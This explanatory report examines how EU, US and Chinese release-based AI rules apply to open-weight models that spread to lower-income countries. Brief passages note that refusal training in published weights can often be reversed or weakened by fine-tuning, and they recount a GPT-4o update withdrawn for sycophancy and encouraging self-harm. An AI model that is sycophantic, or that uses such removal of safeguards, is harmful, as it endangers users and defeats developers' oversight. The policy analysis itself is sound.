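# Can release-based AI rules follow open-weight models into lower-income countries?

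## What release-based duties are, and what tracking a model would require

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download and run. According to the OECD's *AI openness*, such models made up more than half of the commercially available foundation models in 2025. Foundation models are large general-purpose models on which developers build other products. Many AI laws impose release-based duties, which are legal obligations that a party takes on by being the first to make a model available.

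The arrangement suits a product that stays on its maker's computers. Open-weight models can be downloaded and run elsewhere, and cheap ones, many of them Chinese, now have users across lower-income countries (those the World Bank classes as low-income or lower-middle-income). Whether a duty owed by a company in Hangzhou or California has any effect at a clinic in Tanzania depends on what happens to the model between its release and its use there.

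### Weights, and what people do with them

A language model consists of a fairly short program and a very long list of numbers, called weights. During training, the developer runs huge quantities of text through the model and adjusts the weights until the model predicts that text well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with more than 100 expert contributors, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. The result is a set of files, and anyone who has them can run the model without repeating the training.

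Some developers keep a model entirely private. Others offer hosted access, where the weights stay on the developer's machines and people use the model through a chat application or an API, which lets a customer's software send requests over the internet and get answers back. In an open-weight release, the developer gives out the weights, usually without the training data or training code, which is why "open source" is the wrong name for most of these models.

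Anyone with the files can also change them. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as court judgments in Bengali, at a small fraction of the original cost. Quantisation, the most common form of compression, stores each parameter less precisely so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. The 405 billion parameters of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B take up 810 gigabytes at 16 bits (two bytes) each and 405 gigabytes at 8 bits. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Beyond Release* that the 16-bit version needs at least eleven of Nvidia's H100 processors and the 8-bit version at least eight. Distillation trains a small model to imitate the outputs of a large one. All of these methods produce a derivative, a model made from another model, and some of them make it less accurate.

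### What the developer can see and undo

Every request to a closed model passes through servers that the developer controls. The developer can check who its customers are, log their requests, filter inputs and outputs, ban accounts, fix faults or withdraw the model. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) compare two OpenAI models in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then restored the old version after outside evaluators found the new one sycophantic and prone to encourage self-harm. It could not do this with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which is downloaded over 3 million times a month from the hosting platform Hugging Face. If OpenAI stopped distributing it, existing copies would still work.

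Bengio and colleagues state that nobody can roll back all the copies of a published model. Platforms such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which stops many casual users, but a motivated user can find a copy stored or uploaded elsewhere. The developer of an open-weight model also cannot make anyone install repairs.

Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the open-weight GLM models, wrote a risk framework with the safety organisation Concordia AI. In that document, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) concede that after release "developers lose the ability to observe or trace the model's ultimate use". They also note that many standard safety protocols assume the developer can still restrict access, monitor use or reverse a release.

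The contrast between open and closed developers is easy to exaggerate. Tse and colleagues add that closed developers also have only a narrow view of what their customers' products are for. In *Beyond Open vs. Closed* (2024), Bateman, Baer and colleagues called the monitoring of closed models immature and uneven, and doubted that anyone could tell how often its theoretical advantage was realised in practice. A releaser (the organisation that first publishes the weights) can sometimes keep records too. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), by the developers of a Swiss open model, describes a download page that records each person's agreement to an acceptable-use policy. The record shows who took a copy from that page, but not what they did with it.

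Open-weight models are also attractive because once a ministry has downloaded the weights and built a service on them, no foreign company can alter or switch off its copy of the model.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The irreversibility of a release matters more because open-weight models are months, rather than years, behind the best closed models. Estimates of the gap vary with who measures it and how.

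Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of open-weight models on prominent benchmarks, and the caption of their chart gives the lag as approximately one year. The chart uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI, the research group that maintains the index, had already estimated an average lag of three months in October 2025. In May 2026 it found an average of four months for the year so far, which *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described as a slight widening. Most of the difference between the one-year figure and Epoch AI's estimates therefore comes from method, not from open-weight models catching up since February.

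The latest figures, from 3 December 2026, are in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which used a different index and matched each open-weight model to the first public closed model with an equal score. The leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. These lags grow daily until a better open-weight model is released, and Kimi's was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November. Lags at launch show little sign of a trend. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025. Raschka could compare only public models, and the laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

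On more specific tests the lag tends to be longer. For skill at cyberattacks, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, gives a gap of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported Epoch AI's own measure in October. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's testing centre, CAISI, rated that June 2026 model about level overall with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025. The lag also varies with the choice of benchmark. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 on tests with private ones, perhaps because public questions end up in training data.

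So "less than one year" still holds in December 2026, though most recent measurements are closer to three to seven months. A rule that keeps some capability inside closed services delays wider access by roughly that long, until an open-weight release matches it.

### Four moments at which a duty can attach

Suppose a company in Hangzhou trains a model and publishes the weights. A software firm in Dar es Salaam fine-tunes it to answer questions about medicines in Swahili, and a clinic installs the result on its own computer. The model then states a wrong dose, and a patient falls ill.

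A training-based duty would apply to the Hangzhou company before it published anything, for instance by requiring it to report a very large training run. A release-based duty applies to the same company when it publishes the model, and might require it to test the model first or to document it. A use-based duty would fall on the firm or the clinic, which might have to keep a pharmacist in the loop. A harm-based duty, such as liability to the patient, arises only after the injury, and someone then has to work out who bears it. Casper and colleagues point out that open-weight models often pass between many parties in several jurisdictions, which makes that hard. Real laws mix these types. The EU AI Act, for example, uses training compute (the number of arithmetic operations spent on training) to sort the models whose release it regulates.

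Legislators understandably like release as a trigger, since few organisations can train a strong model, their names are known, and publication is a single public act that comes before most of the possible harm. But the fine-tuning, the installation and the wrong dose all come after release, and in this example they happen in a country whose legislature may have had no say in the duty.

### Reach, sight and effect

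"Tracking" a model can mean several things, and a rule may manage one while failing at the others. Three tests keep them apart.

- **Reach:** is an identifiable party legally bound? The Hangzhou company may be, if some law covers its release. An anonymous account that uploads an altered copy is not identifiable, whatever the law provides.
- **Sight:** can an authority learn that the model is in use? Download counts help a little. They show that somebody fetched gpt-oss-120b 3 million times in a month, and leave open how many of those copies anyone ran, where, and for what.
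- **Effect:** does the duty change what runs on the user's machine? If a regulator orders a repair and the clinic never installs it, the answer is no.

A duty can pass one of these tests and fail another. A duty to publish documentation has reach, but by itself it has no effect on the clinic's computer. A duty can also have effect without sight. For open-weight models this may be the most valuable combination, because every faithful copy keeps what the developer built into the weights before release. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that removing harmful material from the training data can prevent malicious fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added afterwards, though it may weaken some useful abilities. Casper and colleagues are more guarded about such filtering. In some studies it has markedly reduced models' knowledge of topics related to biological weapons, but one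 attempt on gpt-oss did not work, and filtering seems to do little for simpler tendencies such as toxic language.

Safeguards outside the weights are less durable, because a user can switch off a filter that came with the download. Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, is in the weights, but AISI found that anyone who has them can often reverse it easily. It can also be weakened by accident. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data weakened a model's safety behaviour, so the firm in Dar es Salaam could undo part of what a release-based duty had achieved without intending to or noticing.

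### Release is not access

All this assumes the clinic can run the model. Solaiman and colleagues distinguish release, which makes a component available, from access, which is whether a given person can use it. They divide access into resourcing (hardware and money), technical usability (the skill needed to use the model, and the interfaces that reduce it) and utility, which includes whether the model works in the user's language.

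The hardware alone excludes most people. Solaiman and colleagues put the processors for Llama 3.1 405B at $200,000 or more for the 8-bit version and $300,000 for the 16-bit version, and those for DeepSeek v3 at $256,000, all at early-2025 prices and excluding servers. The current leader is far bigger, with 3 trillion parameters according to Franzen (2026) in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. Even at 4 bits each, the parameters would take up 1.5 terabytes. That would fill the memory of about eleven Nvidia H200 processors, which would cost some $350,000 at the same prices, and leave none for running the model.

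Connectivity and language can also be barriers. Over a steady 10-megabit-per-second connection, the full 810-gigabyte Llama model takes seven and a half days to download. An 8-billion-parameter model at 4 bits is 4 gigabytes and takes under an hour. Bateman and colleagues observed that a model with a very permissive licence can still perform poorly in languages other than English.

These obstacles lead people either to managed hosting, where use is easier to monitor, or to small derivatives on local machines, where it is harder. In managed hosting, a company runs the open-weight model on its own servers and charges by the amount of text. The user needs no processors of their own, and an identifiable business again handles every request, though quite possibly in a third country. For local use, Solaiman and colleagues note that distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 can run on a personal computer,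 and that such use is hard or impossible to monitor. Fine-tuning for a neglected language also produces a derivative, so the model that answers a question in Swahili may be several steps removed from the one whose release a law regulated.

### The path from releaser to user

A typical route to a user in a lower-income country runs as follows. Some models skip steps or repeat them.

1. **Announcement.** The developer presents the model, sometimes before there is anything to download. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3.1 Pro in late October 2026 and promised the weights for 4 November. Until the weights are out, the developer can still change its mind.
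2. **Release.** The releaser uploads the weights to a platform, normally with a licence and a model card, a document on the model's purpose, tests and limits. This is the moment at which release-based duties attach.
3. **Copying.** Other people and companies store the files on their own pages and servers. Such a copy is a mirror, and the releaser need not know that it exists.
4. **Modification.** Downstream modifiers, meaning anyone other than the original developer who changes the model, compress it, fine-tune it or merge it with others. The lineage, the chain of parent models, grows longer. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) describes a "documentation decay problem" here: safety information comes loose from the derivatives as people pass them on.
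5. **Hosting or installation.** A cloud company offers the model as a service, or somebody loads it onto a local server, a laptop or a phone. Only in the first case does an outside party handle the requests.
6. **Deployment.** A business, ministry or charity puts the model into its own work or service, as the firm and the clinic did, and becomes its deployer. It often adds an interface in a local language, and the product may carry a name that gives no hint of the model underneath.
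7. **Use.** A person asks a question and acts on the answer, with or without a connection. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) has an example from East Africa, where farmers photograph cassava leaves and a small model stored on the phone itself diagnoses the plant, even where there is no network coverage.

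## Who is bound at release under the European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Since 2 August 2025, its Chapter V has put duties on companies that release general-purpose AI models, a category that includes most of the language models people download. Only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can enforce these duties, which it does through its AI Office.

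The Act binds a releaser such as the Hangzhou company only if its model is general-purpose and the company has placed it on the EU market as its provider. An exemption for open-source models may remove some duties, unless the law presumes that the model poses a systemic risk. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets these conditions. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

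### Whether the model is general-purpose

The Act defines a general-purpose model by its "significant generality" and its ability to do a wide range of tasks competently. Nobody can check these qualities quickly, so the European Commission uses an indicator. It treats a model as general-purpose if its training compute exceeded 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP) and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. This threshold is roughly the compute needed to train a billion-parameter model on a large amount of data.

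If the indicator conflicts with the definition, the definition applies. A system trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that can only transcribe speech is not a general-purpose model, but an unusually versatile chat model trained with less than 10²³ FLOP could be one. The phone model that diagnoses cassava leaves does a single narrow task, so its developer would have no obligations under Chapter V, however many farmers used it.

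### Whether it is on the EU market, and who put it there

The provider is whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. "Placing on the market" means making the model available there for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. The European Commission counts a model's first upload to a public repository for direct download in the EU as placing it on the market. The provider is the company that developed and uploaded the model, wherever it is based, not the platform that hosts the files.

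The Hangzhou company becomes a provider under the Act when it uploads its weights to Hugging Face. The upload also makes the model available in Dar es Salaam, but that doesn't affect whether the company is a provider. The Tanzanian software firm has no duties under the Act while it sells its medicines assistant only in Tanzania. If it sold the assistant in the EU, it would have duties for that product, but it would become the provider of a new model only if its fine-tuning used more than about a third of the original training compute.

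A releaser that first supplies a model outside the EU can also avoid being its provider under the Act by clearly and unequivocally excluding distribution and use in the EU, including use inside other companies' products. If another company then builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU, that company becomes the model's provider. Without the exclusion, the releaser is still the provider.

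Meta's 2024 licence for the image-reading Llama 3.2 models withheld rights from people and companies based in the EU, but let end users there use products that contained the models. This partial exclusion would probably not meet the Commission's test, which came later. If a releaser excluded the EU completely, its model could still spread through the rest of the world without any of the documents that EU law would have required.

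### What the open-source exemption removes

The European Commission's *Article 53*, an online edition of the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, lists the main duties of every provider. Providers must keep technical documentation for the authorities, inform companies that build the model into their own systems, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. A separate article requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it, whom the AI Office can contact instead. The online edition includes the changes made by the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the Omnibus gives businesses more time to meet the rules for high-risk AI systems. It did not change the four duties in Article 53.

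An open-weight model can escape some of these duties, though publishing the weights is not enough. The European Commission applies three conditions.

The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. A research-only licence does not qualify, nor does one that requires a separate agreement above a certain number of users, as Meta's Llama 3.1 licence does at 700 million a month. The licence may include proportionate safety restrictions on use.

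The provider must not charge for the model, directly or indirectly. A licence that is free for academics but not for businesses counts as charging, and so does offering the model only on the provider's own paid platform. Selling optional extras does not count, so a developer can publish the weights for free and also sell a hosted version, as several Chinese companies do to earn money from their models.

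The provider must also publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. The usage information must cover at least the kinds of input and output, the model's capabilities and limitations, and the technical means of building it into a system.

The exemption gives open-weight developers a legal reason to collect less information about their users. The Commission treats collecting personal data in exchange for access as a form of payment, unless the data are used only for the model's security and bring no commercial gain. Developers may verify users for safety reasons if they do not discriminate, for example by country of origin. But a developer that records who downloads its model for any wider purpose could lose the exemption.

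The table lists the duties that still apply to a model that meets all three conditions, alongside those for a model with systemic risk, which can never be exempt.

| Duty | Exempt open-weight model | Model with systemic risk | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation, with training process and test results | No | Yes | AI Office and national authorities, on request |
| Documentation for companies that build on the model | No | Yes | Those companies |
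| EU copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Nobody, unless the provider publishes it or an authority asks |
| Summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Anyone |
| Representative in the EU, for providers elsewhere | No | Yes | AI Office |
| Cooperation with the authorities | Yes | Yes | The authorities |
| Notification of the model to the Commission | No | Yes | The Commission |
| Evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports and cybersecurity | No | Yes | AI Office; for incidents, also national authorities where appropriate |

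The European Commission confirms in its FAQ on the guidelines that the exemption covers the duty to appoint a representative. Dropping the documentation duty makes some sense, since an open model already discloses much of what the documents would contain. It is harder to see why openness should make a representative unnecessary. A developer in Hangzhou that releases its model under a suitable licence must still have a copyright policy and publish a training summary, but it doesn't have to appoint anyone in the EU to answer for either.

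### When the law presumes a systemic risk

Under the Act, a model poses systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes this once the cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks. Since developers plan their computing budgets in advance, that deadline can fall before training finishes. The notification must give the estimated compute to two significant figures and explain the estimation method.

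The provider may argue that its model is not among the most advanced despite its training compute, but not that its safeguards have removed the risk. The European Commission regards safeguards as part of compliance, not as grounds for removing a model from the category. All the duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the provider's argument.

The Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The criteria, listed in Annex XIII, include the number of parameters, benchmark results and reach. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once its provider has made it available to 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. People can download weights without registering, so this count may hardly reflect an open-weight model's popularity. It also excludes users outside the EU.

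### Where four open-weight models fall

A common estimate of training compute is 6 × parameters × tokens, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Each token requires about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four to work out how the parameter should change. Many large models have a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of the parameters for any one token. For these models, the estimate includes only the active parameters, meaning those used for each token.

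The inputs below are the figures that the developers published for each model. GLM-5, from Z.ai, dates from February 2026.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Share of 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6 billion | 36 trillion | 1.3 × 10²³ | 1.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.2 billion | 36 trillion | 1.8 × 10²⁴ | 18% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion (of 671 billion) | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 33% |
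| GLM-5 | 40 billion (of 744 billion) | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10²⁴ | 68% |

All four models fall between the two thresholds, though Qwen3-0.6B only just exceeds the lower one. Alibaba trained it on so much text that it passes 10²³ FLOP with well under a billion parameters. Excluding the parameters that only store the model's vocabulary leaves about 0.44 billion and lowers the estimate to 9.5 × 10²² FLOP, below the threshold. The European Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the true value, so Alibaba could defend either figure. It could also argue that such a small model lacks the generality the definition requires.

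At the upper end, GLM-5 would need another 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to reach the threshold for systemic risk, a little under half of what the table shows. It may have used that much, because the table covers only the main training run, whereas for systemic risk the Commission counts all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. This includes later fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data that the developer keeps private, including discarded samples. Outsiders can seldom estimate these amounts, so a regulator working from published figures can tell that GLM-5 is close to the threshold but not whether it is above or below it.

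The largest open-weight models are probably over the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. If only 2% of the 3 trillion parameters in Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro were active for each token, training on 28 trillion tokens, about as many as Z.ai used for GLM-5, would take it past the threshold. If about 5% were active, as in GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V3, 11 trillion tokens would be enough. All the duties in the right-hand part of the duties table would then apply to Moonshot, whatever the model's licence.

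A model's parameter count alone does not determine whether it reaches the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute. Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the Act, equates that threshold with models of about 70 billion parameters or more. DeepSeek-V3 has nearly ten times that many parameters, but its training used a third of the threshold compute.

### What this means for small models

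Models that run on a clinic's computer or a cheap phone are unlikely to cross the upper threshold. To reach it, an 8.2-billion-parameter model would have to train on about 200 trillion tokens, between five and six times what Alibaba used for Qwen3. Unless the Commission designates such a model, its provider need not test it for dangerous capabilities, report incidents, or tell the Commission that it exists.

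Alibaba made the small Qwen3 models partly by distillation from larger ones, and many developers do the same. Under the guidelines, the compute that went into the larger model does not count towards the smaller one's total, although the compute used to generate private synthetic data for it does. A small model can thus acquire some of the abilities of a model above 10²⁵ FLOP while staying far below that threshold. If the developer instead starts from the larger model's weights, for instance by removing parts of it, the earlier compute does count.

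The Act delays even the light duties for older models. Providers that placed a model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Alibaba published Qwen3 in April 2025 and DeepSeek published V3 in December 2024, so neither company is yet in breach if it has no training summary for these models. Z.ai has no such grace period for GLM-5. Older models stay in use after newer ones appear, and the EU's rules have so far required nothing for the offline copies of Qwen3 now in use.

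Under the Act, a small model with an open-source licence eventually comes with a training summary, a copyright policy and some public information about use. None of these involves a safety test. A regulator in a lower-income country would be wrong about nearly all open-weight models of this size if they assumed that lawful availability in Europe meant a model had passed a European safety check.

### Enforcement since August 2026

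The Commission could not enforce these rules for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The unit responsible for evaluations had 36 staff, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that by October the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

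The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their safety duties, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers. The office has also opened a complaint tool, a channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build on other developers' models.

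Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, described two sets of Commission requests in Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they protect their models from theft, what access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. A developer of open weights could say little about monitoring. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. It chose developers that had not published the training summary or had ignored informal enquiries.

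Virkkunen did not name the recipients. Chinese developers of open-weight models may well be among them, but no one has publicly confirmed that the Commission has asked any of them for information or that any has notified it of a model. The Act requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk. A Chinese open-weight model on that list would be public evidence of a notification or a designation. Publicly known enforcement concerns American companies. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) noted that in November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

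A provider can show that it complies with the Act by following a voluntary code that the Commission has approved. The Commission's page on the code, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025), listed 21 full signatories in early September 2026, plus xAI, which signed only the safety chapter. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai were not listed, but Meta was also absent, so Chinese companies are not the only ones staying out. Amazon, Google, Mistral and OpenAI have all released open weights and signed the code, so open release does not prevent a company from signing. Companies that don't sign are still bound by the Act. They must show compliance in another way, such as by comparing their measures with the code's, and can expect more requests for information.

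Reports sometimes confuse this code with another on labelling AI-generated content. About 190 organisations had signed the labelling code by the end of July, according to CADE Project's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories*. Huxiu found no Chinese model developers among them, and the only Chinese company it found was the computer maker Lenovo. Huxiu attributes the developers' absence to a dilemma in which signing and promoting open weights in Europe might lead Beijing to restrict exports of advanced models, while not doing so means case-by-case scrutiny by the EU. This explanation is informed speculation, since the companies have not given their reasons.

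The Commission's leverage over a reluctant provider depends on the provider's business in Europe. Alibaba has customers there, and Huxiu reports that Siemens is building Alibaba's Qwen models into its software for managing industrial products. A fine based on worldwide turnover would therefore be serious for Alibaba. A laboratory that only gives away weights and has no European office or representative has much less to lose. The Commission can also order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesman mentioned this power in September.

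The AI Office has more authority over Chinese developers that run their own chat services in Europe. CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* explains that the Omnibus made the Office the sole supervisor of AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. That role covers the developer's own app, but not copies of the weights that other people run.

### What reaches other countries

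A regulator in Tanzania or Bangladesh has no powers under the Act, but can use whatever a provider publishes to comply with it. The clearest example is the summary of training content, which providers must make public in a standard format. Its usefulness depends on what the provider discloses, and many developers had published only cursory information or none at all by August 2026, according to Euractiv. Even a complete summary contains no test results.

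The copyright policy is less likely to help regulators outside the EU. The provider must have one, but European Commission guidance on Article 53 mentions no duty to publish it, and only the training summary has to be public. Even if it were published, a policy written for EU copyright law would contain very little of use to a foreign health or consumer regulator.

The Act does not require a model card by name, but an open-weight developer that wants the exemption has to publish the model's capabilities, limitations and technical requirements, and usually does so in a model card. This is probably the exemption's most useful effect for regulators elsewhere, because a closed developer gives similar information only to the companies that build on its model, and a firm that sells nothing in the EU has no obvious right to it. However, developers who release derivatives of an open-weight model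 might not include the original card.

Most of what a safety regulator would want stays with the European Commission, including technical documentation, notifications, incident reports and replies to requests for information. Providers submit their documents through a confidential platform called EU SEND, according to the Commission. A notification would contain the compute figure that outsiders have to guess for GLM-5 or Kimi K3.1 Pro. Article 78 of the Act lets the Commission share confidential information with regulators in other countries that have a confidentiality agreement with it. A government that depends heavily on open-weight models could ask for such an agreement.

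Any safety work that Moonshot built into its weights to satisfy the EU would also be present in every unmodified copy used in Dar es Salaam. But the Act defines systemic risk by its impact on the EU market, and the European Commission describes the duty as assessing and mitigating risks "at Union level". Some dangers, such as help with making weapons, are much the same everywhere. A tendency to give wrong drug doses in Swahili would matter more in Tanzania than in the EU, and Chapter V does not require any provider to look for it.

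## Who is bound at release in the United States and China

Most leading open-weight models come from American or Chinese companies. The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU AI Act, though California and New York have passed laws that apply when a company releases a very large model. China mostly regulates AI services offered to its own public, but in October 2026 its Ministry of Commerce began requiring registration before companies send certain AI technologies abroad.

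### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature first passed a version that applied to developers based on how much they spent on computing. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's.

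| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Compute test | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Revenue test for the main duties | More than $500 million in the previous year | More than $500 million in the previous year |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
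| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The compute test is set at ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Under California's act, a developer that meets both tests must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, defined as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model. A developer that meets only the compute test must publish a shorter report, which includes the model's intended uses and supported languages. A regulator in Tanzania could at least use that report to check whether the developer claims that its model works in Swahili.

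Neither act exempts open-weight models. SB 53 counts a model as deployed once the developer makes it available to others for use, modification or copying, which fits publishing weights. The developer must explain in its framework how it protects unreleased weights from theft, but this duty ends for a model once its weights are published. The duty to report incidents continues, though the developer of an open-weight model would probably learn of incidents from news reports.

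Foreign developers are not exempt either. New York's act covers models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, and a model that New Yorkers can download would arguably qualify. Collecting a penalty from a company with no American office or assets would be harder.

Most Chinese open-weight models probably fall below the American compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, so the acts would exclude them regardless of jurisdiction. Z.ai's GLM-5 used an estimated 6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 7% of the threshold. Alibaba's largest open Qwen3 model has 22 billion active parameters and trained on 36 trillion tokens, which gives 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 5%. Alibaba easily passes the revenue test because the acts count affiliates' income, but that makes no difference while its open models remain below the compute threshold. If 5% of the parameters in Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro were active for each token,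 Moonshot would have needed about 110 trillion training tokens to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, nearly four times as many as Z.ai used for GLM-5. Very heavy reinforcement learning after the main training run could narrow that gap, but outsiders cannot tell how much Moonshot did.

The two acts therefore mainly bind large American laboratories, whose most capable models are mostly closed. The acts also face federal opposition. In December 2025, President Trump directed the Justice Department by executive order to challenge state AI laws in court.

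### The export rule that left out published weights

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, advised the federal government to monitor the risks of open-weight models instead of restricting them. It recommended collecting evidence and preparing to act if the evidence worsened. One chapter of its report, *Geopolitical Considerations*, acknowledged that monitoring could cover little, because American developers cannot determine when or how military researchers abroad use their weights.

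Six months later the Commerce Department tried to control weights directly, but only those of closed models. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, published in January 2025, added an entry, ECCN 4E091, to the list of goods and technologies that need an export licence. The entry covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. A company would have needed a licence to send such weights to almost any country, with exceptions for companies based in the United States and 18 allied countries. The rule also covered some weights produced abroad with American chips.

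The department excluded published weights for two reasons. American export regulations generally do not apply to technology that anyone can obtain and freely pass on, and a freely downloadable model fits that description. The department also judged that, for now, the benefits of open-weight models outweighed their risks.

The rule also excluded any closed model less capable than the best open-weight one, since requiring a licence for it would have protected little. As open-weight models improved, fewer closed models would have needed a licence. In Raschka's December 2026 comparison, Kimi K3.1 Pro equals a closed model released three months earlier. By that measure, only closed models released in roughly the last three months would still need a licence.

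None of this took effect. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026), an analysis for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, recounts the withdrawal and concludes that the US government has no legal tool for controlling published weights. In July 2025, the administration's AI Action Plan encouraged American companies to release open-weight models.

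### The federal arrangement for early access

In June 2026 President Trump ordered the creation of a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes how the arrangement has worked in practice. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited access to GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

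These were closed models. Since nobody can recall published weights, a review of an open-weight model would have to take place before the release.

No published rule requires open-weight models to go through the US government's risk review before release. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues for extending the review to them, but even an extended review would be voluntary. An American company such as Amazon has good reasons to cooperate with its own government before releasing a model. The Chinese company Moonshot has few reasons to cooperate with the US government, and Beijing might object to its giving unreleased weights to American officials. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the review framework, so outsiders cannot check whether any American open-weight model has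 gone through it.

### Proposals to ban or label Chinese models

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 started a wider argument in Washington. Even sceptical observers rated Kimi K3 about level with the best public models from early in the year, according to Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds*. Cheung and Wang note that by late July the discussion had moved towards banning open-weight models by country of origin or requiring labels showing their origin.

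Some supporters of restrictions fear that cheap Chinese models will make American companies dependent on China. Others want to punish alleged theft, since officials accuse Chinese developers of training their models on the outputs of American ones. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions for this in July. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on China, argues that risks remain even when an American company runs a Chinese model on its own computers.

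Tech Policy Press would outlaw open-weight models that fail a safety assessment, whatever their country of origin. This would be easier to justify to other countries than a ban by origin, and it would also cover unsafe American models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, takes a similar position. After critics accused the company of supporting a ban on open weights, he denied it, called models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and supported mandatory testing of sufficiently capable models, open or closed. This account of his position comes from *Responsibility follows control* on dri.es, the website of the software developer Dries Buytaert, who favours open weights.

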